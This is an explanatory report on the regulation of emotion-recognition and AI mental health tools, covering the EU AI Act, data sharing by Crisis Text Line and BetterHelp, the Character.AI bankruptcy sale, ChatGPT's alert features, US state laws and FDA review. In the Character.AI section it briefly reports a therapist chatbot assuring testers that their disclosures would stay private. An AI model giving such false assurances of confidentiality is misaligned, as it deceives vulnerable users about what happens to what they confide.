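Cogito, one of the companies in Christl's study of call-centre monitoring, sells software to deliver "empathy at scale". Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that the European ban covers inferring the emotions of workers, but not those of customers. A call centre may therefore use software to tell an agent that a caller is getting impatient, but managers may not use it to track how angry the agent sounds. The guidelines also allow emotion recognition for an agent's own training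 if the results are not shared with personnel managers and do not affect the agent's job.

Managers can use the permitted measurement of callers' emotions to judge workers, for example by ranking agents by how happy their callers sound. Agents who handle complaints will do badly on this measure. The software could also rate callers differently by race or accent, and the agents who served them would bear the consequences.

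Suppose an employer offers a wellbeing app that listens to an employee's voice each morning and estimates stress or low mood. The employer might call this a medical purpose, but the medical exception is narrow under the guidelines. It excludes general monitoring of stress at work, and a system meant to detect burnout or depression in the workplace would remain illegal. The article has no exception for consent either, presumably because an employee may find it hard to refuse an employer's offer. The ban would not cover an app that uses a questionnaire or analyses a written diary, and it probably doesn't cover a voice app that an employee buys privately.

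The ban allows a doctor to use the same voice software to detect depression in a patient, because the patient is neither a worker nor a pupil there and the purpose is medical. The software may be no more accurate in the clinic, but the doctor can follow up a false alarm with an interview and has a duty of confidentiality. An employer's occupational health clinic is a harder case because the purpose may be treatment, but the patient is also an employee and could lose their job if a manager learns the result.

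### Duties for the systems that remain legal

The Act classes permitted emotion recognition as high-risk, along with software that screens job applicants. Developers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, check their data for bias, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. Employers will have to tell workers before using such a system on them. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but a regulation called the Digital Omnibus postponed them shortly before then.

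| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on emotion recognition at work and in education | 2 February 2025 |
| Fines for breaking the ban | 2 August 2025 |
| Duty to tell people that emotion recognition is in use | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for emotion recognition and hiring software | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices | 2 August 2028, postponed from 2 August 2027 |

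Fines for breaking the ban can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The Act's requirement that developers check emotion recognition software for bias has been postponed until December 2027, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. The duty to inform people was not postponed, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, so a call centre that analyses customers' emotions must already tell them.

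The duty to inform could also affect clinical voice screening. Kintsugi promoted software that was "invisible to the patient", and a European clinic could not lawfully hide such a tool if it counted as emotion recognition. The Act is unclear on whether it does, since depression is a diagnosis and not simply an emotion. A developer could argue that its product detects an illness and does not infer feelings.

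The 2026 changes may make bias easier to measure. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that they widen the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. To check whether its test marks down autistic applicants, a company would need to know which applicants are autistic, and few people will tell a prospective employer that. The company could instead recruit autistic volunteers and compare their scores with those of other people in similar jobs, without any employer seeing the results.

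## What happens to what users confide

Emotion recognition software infers feelings that people may have kept to themselves, but people who text a crisis line, sign up for online counselling or talk to a companion chatbot describe their feelings, often in more detail than they would to a friend. The organisation running the service then holds a written record that it can analyse, share or sell.

### Crisis Text Line and Loris

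Crisis Text Line is an American nonprofit whose counsellors answer text messages from people in distress. In January 2022, Politico reported that it had been sharing data from these conversations with Loris.ai, a company it partly owned. Loris used the data to develop software that helps customer service agents judge the mood of a chat, according to the BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship*.

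The helpline had disclosed this in a 50-paragraph document, which it linked to when people first texted, according to The Waltonian, a student newspaper. Few people in a crisis will read 50 paragraphs, and those who do may feel they have to accept the terms to get help.

Crisis Text Line said the data was "fully scrubbed and anonymized" and that Loris could use it only in a secure environment the helpline controlled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center argued that commercial research on crisis messages is unethical however carefully the helpline anonymizes the data.

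Three days after Politico's report, the helpline ended the arrangement. In *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective*, founding board member danah boyd wrote that "we were wrong to share texter data", and that the sharing had in practice stopped when the helpline changed its leadership. Trujillo (2025), writing for the helpline, adds that the organization made no money from the arrangement and required Loris to return or delete the data. But Loris could still use what it had already learned from the conversations, because software trained on them can keep working after they are deleted.

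### How someone can trace a conversation without a name

Removing names protects people less than it seems to. In its report on the Loris case, Silicon Republic notes that earlier studies found that anonymised records could be traced back to individuals. This is possible because few people have the same combination of details, even when each detail is common.

Suppose a helpline deletes every name and phone number from a million conversations, all from the same year, and then shares them. Each record keeps the date, the texter's state and age, and the conversation. A man knows that his former partner texted the helpline on 3 March. He also knows her state, her age and that her brother had just died.

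| What he knows | Share of conversations that match | Conversations left |
|---|---|---|
| That she texted during the year | All | 1,000,000 |
| The date | 1 in 365 | 2,740 |
| Her state | 3% | 82 |
| Her age, 19 | 5% | 4 |
| Her brother's death | 2% | 0.08 |

On average, 0.08 conversations besides hers would match all four details. If the details are unrelated to one another, there is a 92% chance that hers is the only match, in which case he can read everything she wrote.

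The helpline could make this harder by giving only the month and a wider age band. If the band covered 30% of texters, about 15 other conversations would match. But the text might still mention her workplace or her dog's name. Software that removes people's names could easily leave those details in. And if all the matching conversations were about suicide, he would learn that she had been suicidal even if he couldn't tell which conversation was hers.

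Crisis Text Line says it kept the data in a controlled environment, which would lower the risk because outsiders could not search it. In the next two cases, the data included email addresses or was attached to user profiles, so identifying users would require no tracing.

### BetterHelp and the advertisers

The online counselling company BetterHelp has new customers fill in a questionnaire that asks, for example, whether they have had suicidal thoughts or take medication, according to Fortune (2023). During sign-up, the company promised to use or disclose their health data only for limited purposes such as counselling.

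The FTC alleged that BetterHelp nevertheless gave email addresses, IP addresses and questionnaire information to Facebook, Snapchat, Criteo and Pinterest for advertising. The Blaze reports that more than seven million people were affected. Even without the questionnaire answers, Facebook can match an email address from a counselling company to an account and infer that the account's owner has looked for therapy. One of BetterHelp's brands was called Pride Counseling, so an address from that service could also suggest that its owner was LGBTQ.

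The FTC also accused the company of falsely denying news reports about the sharing in 2020. BetterHelp settled in 2023, so no court ruled on the allegations. It agreed to pay $7.8 million and to stop sharing health data for advertising. The order also requires it to get customers' explicit consent before sharing their personal data with some outside companies, and to set a schedule for how long it keeps data, according to IAPP's *FTC finalizes $7.8M order against BetterHelp over sensitive data sharing* (2023).

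This was the FTC's first action to return money to people whose health data a company had compromised. Divided among seven million people, the payment would be about $1.10 each, but only customers who paid for the service between August 2017 and December 2020 were eligible.

### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters, some of which present themselves as therapists or doctors. The company behind it filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and offered substantially all its assets for sale, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

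Character.AI had told users in its privacy policy that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that a therapist character went further, telling testers from two consumer groups that "anything you share here stays just between you and me". The company argued that its policy already permitted it to transfer user data in a sale, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026).

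On 23 November, a bipartisan group of 42 state and District of Columbia attorneys general asked the bankruptcy court to reject the proposed terms. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) summarises their objection. The sale covered chats from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Users had written about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. Each chat came with the user's profile and IP address, and a risk score if the company had flagged that user.

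The attorneys general objected that Character.AI's privacy policy would not bind the buyer, which could resell users' data or refuse to delete it. If Character.AI gave someone the wrong risk score, the buyer will receive that score too, and a user who does not know it exists cannot ask anyone to correct it.

The bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, was formed on 13 November. Character.AI later disclosed that Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, was backing it, according to Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, describes the contract the bidder signed on 16 November. It required a court order letting the chats move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties". Character.AI gave assurances in the contract about users' consent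 and the treatment of minors, but these would expire when the sale closed.

The states won some independent scrutiny when the court ordered the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman to advise it on any sale of user data, Nguyen (2026) reports for Oregon's justice department in *Keeping Kids Safe*.

Smirks and Pangs won the Character.ai auction with a bid of over $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.ai denies that it is selling user data to a data buyer. It says the chats are moving so that users can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. Under-18s' accounts and data will not transfer. The court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December, and Character.ai expects to complete it around the end of the month.

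The company's distinction is fair, because many users would be upset to lose a conversation they had kept up for years. But someone who confided in a therapist character in 2024 and never came back gains nothing from the transfer. Leaving out minors meets one of the states' strongest objections, though a child who gave a false birth date may be counted as an adult. The bid, which also covers the brand, the apps and the AI models, is about $1.50 per US account, so leaving out the chats of everyone who objected would probably have cost creditors little.

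### The gap in health privacy law

A therapist who sold notes of a patient's sessions could lose their licence. With some exceptions, American courts cannot make a therapist reveal what a patient said in treatment. These duties and protections depend on the therapist being licensed, which a chatbot is not, even if its character claims to be.

Whether the main federal health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), applies also depends on who holds the information. It covers health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, and companies that handle patient data for them. HIPAA will usually apply to a company that runs a chatbot for a hospital's patients, but usually not to one that runs a companion app a patient downloads independently, even if the patient types the same sentence about suicide into both. The law also does not restrict health data once an organisation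 has removed identifying details to the law's standard.

Consumer protection law fills part of the gap. The FTC based its case against BetterHelp on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices (EPIC, 2023). Cases are easiest to bring when a company has broken a clear promise. This gives companies a reason to promise less, since a policy that reserves the right to share data is harder to call deceptive. Crisis Text Line would have been a difficult target because it had disclosed its data sharing and the Act generally does not cover nonprofits.

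Other rules address narrower problems:

- The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule requires many health apps outside HIPAA to tell users if the company discloses their health data without permission.
- Washington State's My Health My Data Act requires consent before a company shares health data for purposes beyond the service a person asked for, and it lets people sue.
- For children under 13, federal law requires a parent's verified permission before a company shares their personal details.
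- Bankruptcy law restricts the sale of personal data if the company's privacy policy prohibited transferring it. The sale must either be consistent with the policy or get the court's approval after an ombudsman has been appointed.

The bankruptcy rule explains why Character.AI and the states disagreed about what the privacy policy allowed. The ombudsman can advise the judge but cannot block a sale.

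### When a chatbot company alerts someone

Confidentiality has limits even in therapy, where a clinician may have to act if a patient is in serious danger or threatens someone else. Chatbot companies now make similar decisions about when to act on what users confide, without having met them.

OpenAI introduced a feature for adults in May 2026 that can alert a friend or relative if a ChatGPT user seems to be at risk of suicide. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how it works:

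1. The user names one adult, who has a week to accept.
2. Automated systems monitor the user's chats for signs of a serious risk of self-harm.
3. If they find such signs, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with them.
4. A small team of trained staff reviews the situation, aiming to finish within an hour.
5. If the reviewers see a serious concern, the contact receives a short message that self-harm came up. It does not quote the chat.

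This gives users much more control than school monitoring software gives pupils. Users choose who receives an alert and can remove that person at any time. They also know when a stranger may read their words because, according to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT sends a conversation for this kind of review only if it has shown the warning. Teenagers have less choice, since their alerts go to the parent or guardian whose account is linked to theirs. People with nobody to name get no benefit from the feature, although isolation may put them at higher risk.

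A false alarm could still be embarrassing or worse. If someone asks ChatGPT for help with a novel about suicide and a reviewer misreads the request, the contact learns that the user discussed suicide. The contact cannot check the context because OpenAI withholds the chat to protect the user's privacy. OpenAI warns contacts that its systems may misinterpret a conversation, but neither of its descriptions of the feature gives a false positive or false negative rate.

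OpenAI has a separate procedure for telling the police about users who may attack others. In June 2025, its automated system flagged an account, and staff banned the user after reviewing it. About a dozen employees discussed alerting Canadian police, according to The Decoder, but management decided against it. Months later, the user became the prime suspect in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

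O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister why the company had not referred the banned account. Reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral. After the shooting, OpenAI discovered that the same person had used a second account. By then, the company had loosened its criteria, so a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI can refer them. O'Leary writes that OpenAI would refer the banned account if it were discovered today.

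That is a weak test of the new criteria, because almost any looser rule would catch a case that is already well known. It would be more useful to know how many other users OpenAI would report to the police under the new criteria, and how many of them would have hurt anyone. O'Leary gives neither number. Attacks are so rare that most referrals could be false alarms, and a visit from armed police can itself be dangerous. The changes are also voluntary, and OpenAI can reverse them at any time (The Next Web, 2026). In April 2026, Canada had no law requiring AI companies to report such threats.

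### Whether fear of an alert changes what people say

People who expect a company to report them may tell a chatbot less, or stop using it. The evidence is mostly indirect. In the monitored schools, one pupil stopped looking up anything personal and others found ways around the software. Limbic's patients suggested that having no human involved helped. But another pupil in the monitored schools wrote messages because staff would read them, so monitoring can also encourage disclosure. These cases come from schools and a health service, and people may behave differently with a companion chatbot.

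A company could easily overlook such an effect in its own data. Suppose 1,000 users are in danger, 600 of them tell the chatbot, and the system detects half of those, or 300. If fear of an alert then reduces the number who tell it to 400, and the system still detects half, it will find 200. Sensitivity measured on the conversations is 50% both times, even though the system now finds 100 fewer people. The 200 people who now keep quiet also say nothing that would prompt the chatbot to suggest a helpline.

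A randomised trial could measure whether the alert feature leads people to hide suicidal thoughts from ChatGPT or to seek help elsewhere. OpenAI could offer the feature to a random half of a group of volunteers first, then ask all of them about both in confidence. Comparing people who turn the feature on with people who don't would be less informative, because those who choose it may already be more willing to talk.

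### Protections that outsiders can check

Users have little reason to trust a promise of confidentiality that only the company can verify. Four protections allow at least some independent checking.

With local processing, the model runs on the user's phone and the conversation never leaves it. A researcher can test this by recording what the app sends over the internet, or by switching off the connection and seeing whether the app still works. The drawback is that the company's reviewers cannot see when a user is in crisis. The app could still offer to send a message directly from the phone to a contact the user has chosen, but no trained person would check the alert first.

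Deleting chats after a short period limits what a company can share, leak or sell. If Character.AI deleted chats after 30 days, a buyer who took over the company on 31 December would receive only those from December. Auditors can check that chats are deleted by creating test accounts, waiting until the deadline has passed and searching the company's databases and backups. Users who want to keep old conversations could ask the company to keep them, or store them on their own devices.

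A ban on training with users' chats is harder to verify. An auditor can put invented sentences into test conversations and later check whether a new model can complete them. If it can, the company has almost certainly used the chats, but a failure proves little because models do not memorise everything they learn from. Access to the company's records of its training data would give a better answer. Keeping chats out of training from the start is also better because removing a person's data from a trained model may be difficult, as O'Dea and colleagues warn about phone data.

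A company can also commit to deleting chats when it is sold, unless the user agrees to the transfer. BetterHelp's order already requires consent before some disclosures, and a bankruptcy court could attach a similar condition to a sale. The court's order would be public, so users and regulators could see what the buyer had to do. The judge in the Character.AI case could still impose such a condition to protect adults' chats. But under the contract signed in November, the order must not impose obligations the buyer has not accepted, so a strict condition might lead Smirks and Pangs to withdraw. The seller has named a backup bidder in case that deal does not close.

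## Who answers for an AI mental health tool in the United States

Privacy law limits what a company may do with a person's words, but it does little for someone a tool has wrongly assessed. The European Union's AI Act puts duties on developers and on the organisations that use their products. The United States has no such law, so responsibility there depends on state laws about who may offer therapy, federal review of medical devices, a civil rights rule for health care, and ordinary lawsuits.

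### The Illinois law

The governor of Illinois signed the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* on 1 August 2025, and it took effect immediately. Bob Morgan, the legislator who introduced it, argued that people in crisis had "unknowingly turned to AI for help" and that chatbots had pushed them towards dangerous behaviour, according to Capitol Fax's *It's a law* (2025).

The Act bars anyone from offering or advertising therapy to the public in Illinois, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. It defines therapy as any service meant "to diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental health. It exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy.

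Licensed therapists may still use AI for some tasks.

| Task | What the Act allows a licensed therapist |
|---|---|
| Scheduling, billing and messages about appointments | AI allowed |
| Preparing therapy notes | AI allowed, with written notice and consent if it involves recording or transcribing the session |
| Tracking progress in anonymised data | AI allowed, if the therapist reviews the results |
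| Drafting a treatment plan | AI allowed only if the therapist reviews and approves the plan |
| Making therapeutic decisions independently | AI banned |
| Talking with clients about their problems | AI banned |
| Detecting emotions or mental states | AI banned |

The therapist remains fully responsible for whatever the software produces. The notice must state the tool's specific purpose, clients can withdraw their consent, and accepting broad terms of use does not count as consent. The 50-paragraph document that Crisis Text Line linked to would not have met these requirements.

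The ban on detection is the broadest restriction, and the Act does not define "mental states". A psychologist who ran Kintsugi's voice software during a session would almost certainly break the law, and one who relied on a suicide risk score might. The ban applies only to licensed professionals, who are the people best qualified to check a result. An employer or school could use the same software without breaching the ban if no therapist were involved.

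The Act also leaves physicians out of its definition of a licensed professional, so a psychiatrist seems free to use a depression detector that a psychologist is not allowed to use. Read literally, the definition would also stop psychiatrists from offering therapy at all, which legislators almost certainly did not intend.

The Act may prohibit some useful tools. Limbic's chatbot, which was associated with more referrals among minority groups in England, asks people about their symptoms before they see anyone. Under the Act, therapeutic communication includes direct interaction to understand a client's thoughts or emotions, so an Illinois therapist probably could not use a similar chatbot for intake. ChatGPT is harder to classify because OpenAI does not sell it as therapy, but people use it to improve their mental health.

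The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation enforces the Act. It can investigate a suspected violation, hold a hearing and impose a fine of up to $10,000 per violation, depending partly on the harm done. The Act does not define what counts as one violation, so the maximum fine would be $10 million if 1,000 unlawful conversations counted separately, but $10,000 if the product counted once. Fines go to the department, and the Act has no provision for an injured client to sue.

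### Other state laws

Nevada and Utah also passed laws in 2025. Nevada bars companies from offering AI built to practise mental health care or claiming that their AI can provide it, and can fine violators up to $15,000. Utah lets companies offer mental health chatbots, but they must tell users that they are talking to AI and may not sell what users type. The law also limits advertising in the chat.

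By November 2026, Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont had joined Illinois and Nevada in banning AI therapy chatbots, according to *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026). Moen, writing in October for the company behind a mental health app, counts six states in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (2026). That count includes Utah, which regulates these chatbots without banning them, and omits Colorado and Maine. Moen lists only laws whose text is available from an official source, which may explain the omissions.

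Moen also counts twelve companion chatbot laws in eleven states that require companies to disclose that the chatbot is AI and to refer users in crisis to help. These laws cover products, such as Character.AI, that are not presented mainly as therapy. State legislatures introduced around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and governors signed 16, according to a Virginia legislative paper, *Supplementary Report* (2026).

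The Steinberg Institute's *AI and mental health* describes a December 2025 federal executive order that discouraged states from regulating AI. The order cannot repeal state laws, but it may make some legislators more cautious.

### When software counts as a medical device

The FDA treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. The agency's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) applies this definition to psychiatric conditions and includes chatbots that act as therapists. Because the definition depends on the maker's intention, the makers of two apps built on the same language model can have different legal duties.

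The FDA does not review low-risk wellness products. It revised its guidance on them on 6 January 2026. According to Moen's *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (2026), an app that claims to help with stress can qualify for this exemption, but one that claims to help treat an anxiety disorder cannot.

Speakers at an FDA hearing in November 2025 disagreed about the boundary between wellness and medical products, according to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). Hull, a psychologist at Slingshot AI, which makes the wellness chatbot Ash, argued that existing rules deal with the main risks of wellness products. Diana Zuckerman, who runs a health research centre, objected that the two categories overlap and that a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. Zuckerman's objection is stronger, because if someone writes about suicide in a stress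 app, the app's reply could matter as much as a therapist's, even though the maker's claims have not changed.

Some software that advises clinicians is also exempt, under a federal law from 2016. To qualify, the software must support a health professional's decision, not a patient's, and must not analyse medical images or signals. The professional must also be able to review the reasons for a recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software. A program that points out a recent suicide attempt and suggests a safety plan could qualify. A voice classifier probably would not, because it analyses a signal. Clinicians would have trouble reviewing the reasons for a prediction from a suicide model with 650 predictors, like the VA's.

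The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption twice in January 2026. Moen reports that this guidance never mentions AI or mental health, and that the wellness guidance never mentions AI. Developers must therefore work out for themselves how the exemption's conditions apply to a language model that suggests a psychiatric diagnosis.

### What the FDA's advisers said

At the same November meeting, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee to consider a hypothetical therapy chatbot that a clinician prescribes to an adult with major depression who has refused ordinary therapy. The patient uses it alone at home.

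Committee members thought the chatbot could bring help sooner, especially in rural areas, but worried that it would miss signs of danger, give unsafe advice or repeat a bias across many patients. They wanted trials to compare it with something better than a waiting list and to report how often it missed a safety problem. Otherwise, a trial could show an average improvement in symptoms even if the chatbot had missed suicidal messages from a few patients.

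The FDA then changed the product in stages, and members became more concerned each time:

1. People already diagnosed with depression could buy it without a prescription. Members would consider this only for mild cases, with a reliable check of the diagnosis.
2. It would diagnose and treat depression with no clinician involved. Members considered this much riskier.
3. It would do the same for several conditions related to sadness. Members considered this the riskiest version.

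They explained that a diagnosis requires ruling out other illnesses, judging severity and detecting suicidal thoughts, and that AI systems could not do this reliably. The minutes cite no measurements for that judgement, and models have improved since. But better models would not remove all of the difficulty, because a chatbot cannot rule out a thyroid problem without a blood test.

Members were even more cautious about children and adolescents. They also feared a two-tier system in which poorly served groups get a chatbot while others see a clinician.

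The committee's advice does not bind the FDA. Moen found no public follow-up by September 2026, either in new guidance or a second meeting. As of November 2026, the FDA had not authorised any chatbot for mental health care, according to a *Science & Tech Spotlight* published on 20 November by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress. Two companies have advertised an FDA designation that speeds up review, but GAO notes that this does not guarantee authorisation.

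The FDA has authorised other psychiatric software. Its list of AI devices includes six aids for diagnosing autism, according to Moen's *can a chatbot diagnose you?* (2026). In July 2026, the FDA cleared Motivista, which treats symptoms of schizophrenia alongside care from a clinician and does not use generative AI. It has also opened a pilot for digital devices, including ones for depression or anxiety, that patients use during supervised outpatient treatment. A chatbot without FDA authorisation may still be legal, because one sold only for wellness may not need it.

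### The duty to check for discrimination

A tool can satisfy state law and fall outside FDA review but still work worse for one group than another. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 regulation, *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, which lawyers cite as *45 CFR 92.210*, applies that ban to tools that guide care. It imposes three duties:

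1. An organisation must not use a tool to discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability.
2. It must make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure any of those characteristics.
3. It must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool it identifies.

Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* explains that these duties fall on hospitals, other care providers and health insurers. They also cover tools that are not automated, so they would apply to the violence checklist that nurses fill in on a psychiatric ward. They do not fall on a company that only sells software to hospitals, although it may be the only party that knows what data went into the model.

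The regulation's duty to identify tools applies to a suicide score that uses a patient's age or sex, but not to a model without any such input. That leaves out tools such as Kintsugi's, which analysed only the voice yet missed depressed men more often than depressed women. A developer can also take a tool outside the second and third duties by deleting its demographic inputs, although Dang and colleagues never found deletion to be the best way to correct bias. The general ban would still apply, but the hospital would have less reason to look for a problem.

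The regulation also does not specify which errors a hospital should compare, and the fairness criteria can conflict. A hospital could defend a score on the grounds that its flags are equally reliable in every group, while patients in one group complain that it misses them more often.

The Section 1557 rules were still in the federal code in July 2026, according to eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities*. How much they protect patients depends on what regulators accept as a "reasonable" effort, since a hospital could do anything from reading a vendor's brochure to auditing its own records.

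### Two errors in a hospital

Suppose a hospital's suicide risk score classifies a man as low risk, his clinician sends him home, and he dies by suicide a week later. Suppose also that a doctor at the same hospital pastes a Black woman's history of stomach pain into a general-purpose chatbot, which suggests a psychiatric cause. The doctor records that cause, but the woman's pain has a physical one.

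| | Missed suicide risk | False psychiatric label |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Must get FDA authorisation unless the score is exempt | Probably needs no authorisation if it does not market the chatbot for diagnosis |
| Hospital | Must check the score for discrimination if it uses age, sex or race | Has the same duty, because the prompt includes her race |
| Clinician | Must assess the danger, whatever the score | Must make the diagnosis and consider physical causes |
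| FDA | Reviews the score if it is a device that needs authorisation | Probably has no product to review |
| Patient or family | Can ask for records, complain or sue | Can ask for records and a correction, complain or sue |

The man's family would struggle to prove that anyone was at fault. In a malpractice case, they would generally have to show that the clinician's care fell below the professional standard and that this caused the death. The low score alone would not prove this, since even a useful score, like the VA's, can miss most suicides. The family would have a better case if the clinician skipped the usual questions about suicidal thoughts because the score was low. They would also need to know that the hospital had calculated a score.

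At the FDA meeting, committee member Clarkson asked whether developers, clinicians or patients would be responsible once such devices reached the market. Nicholas Jacobson, whose team at Dartmouth built a therapy chatbot called Therabot, thought developers should answer for harm their tools directly cause, though misuse by others complicates this. Andrew Trister of the health technology company Verily said that, in practice, the organisations that deploy a tool are usually liable. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen warned that companies might use FDA authorisation as a shield against people their products had harmed.

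It would make sense to divide responsibility by what each party controls. The developer should answer if the score performs worse than advertised, and the hospital if it sets the threshold too high or has too few staff to follow up flags. The clinician should answer for ignoring other signs of danger. Courts can apportion blame this way only if the hospital records the score, the threshold and the model version, because otherwise each party can blame another.

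The woman with stomach pain may never learn that a chatbot was involved. Federal privacy rules give patients access to most of their health records and let them request corrections. The hospital can refuse if it believes the record is accurate, although she can add a statement of disagreement. Diagnosis is partly judgement, so the hospital can easily defend its refusal. Her record may contain only the doctor's conclusion, not the prompt or the chatbot's reply. Even in Illinois, the written notice covers only recorded or transcribed therapy sessions, so it would not have applied to her.

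A hospital may not know when its doctors use chatbots on their own accounts, which makes it difficult to meet its duty to identify risky tools. It could give staff one approved system that saves each prompt and reply. It could then repeat some prompts with the patient's race changed to check for bias, which the patient could not do herself.

If the same errors happen on a phone at home, there is no hospital or clinician to hold responsible. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health* (Nadkarni, Faust and colleagues, 2026) warns primary care clinicians that patients may mistake a chatbot's output for professional advice and be unable to judge its accuracy. The user can complain to a regulator or sue the company. One lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical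 advice, leading to mental health crisis*. The case raises the question of whether rules about licensed medical advice apply to a chatbot.

### Protection and access

The case for strict limits is that companies should show a therapy product is safe before offering it to people in distress. GAO reports that experts warn it is too early to substitute any chatbot for professional care and that some safeguards may not work. It is also hard for a person in crisis to judge whether a product that sounds like a therapist is as reliable as one.

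The argument against banning AI therapy products is that many people would otherwise have no help. Over a third of Americans live in areas with a shortage of mental health workers, and one in four adults with a mental illness reports unmet need for treatment, according to *Balancing innovation and evidence in the use of AI chatbots* (Bory, 2025). The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) adds that many therapists do not accept insurance. GAO reports that nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 said they had used a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025. A ban on therapy products will not stop them from using general chatbots such as ChatGPT.

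Some evidence suggests that a purpose-built chatbot can help. In a randomised trial, symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders improved more in Therabot users than in people on a waiting list. Jacobson's team had trained Therabot on material written by experts, but staff also read all the messages in near real time and stepped in when needed. The trial is therefore much stronger evidence for a supervised chatbot than for one that people use alone. Because the comparison group was on a waiting list, the trial also doesn't show how Therabot compares with a therapist.

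Illinois bans AI from conducting therapeutic conversations, even when a therapist provides the service and a human reads every message. The law makes no exception for products that succeed in trials or gain FDA authorisation. This seems too rigid. The state could keep its ban on unsupervised therapy but allow trials, followed by limited use under a clinician who can intervene. The FDA's advisers also favoured testing in stages, beginning with clinician oversight.

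Harvard Medicine reports that John Torous, a psychiatrist who served on that committee, has told Congress it could set standards for the FDA or the National Institutes of Health to apply to these tools. National standards could give developers a way to prove a product safe, which a state ban does not. But they would take time, and people are already using the chatbots.

Researchers could also study the effects of the bans by comparing Illinois with similar states before and after August 2025, counting emergency visits for self-harm, new therapy patients and people who wanted help but got none. Emergency visits should fall relative to the other states if the law protects people from dangerous advice, while more people should report going without help if the law mainly removes it. Researchers would also need to survey people about general-purpose chatbots, because those who lose a therapy app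 may confide in ChatGPT instead.
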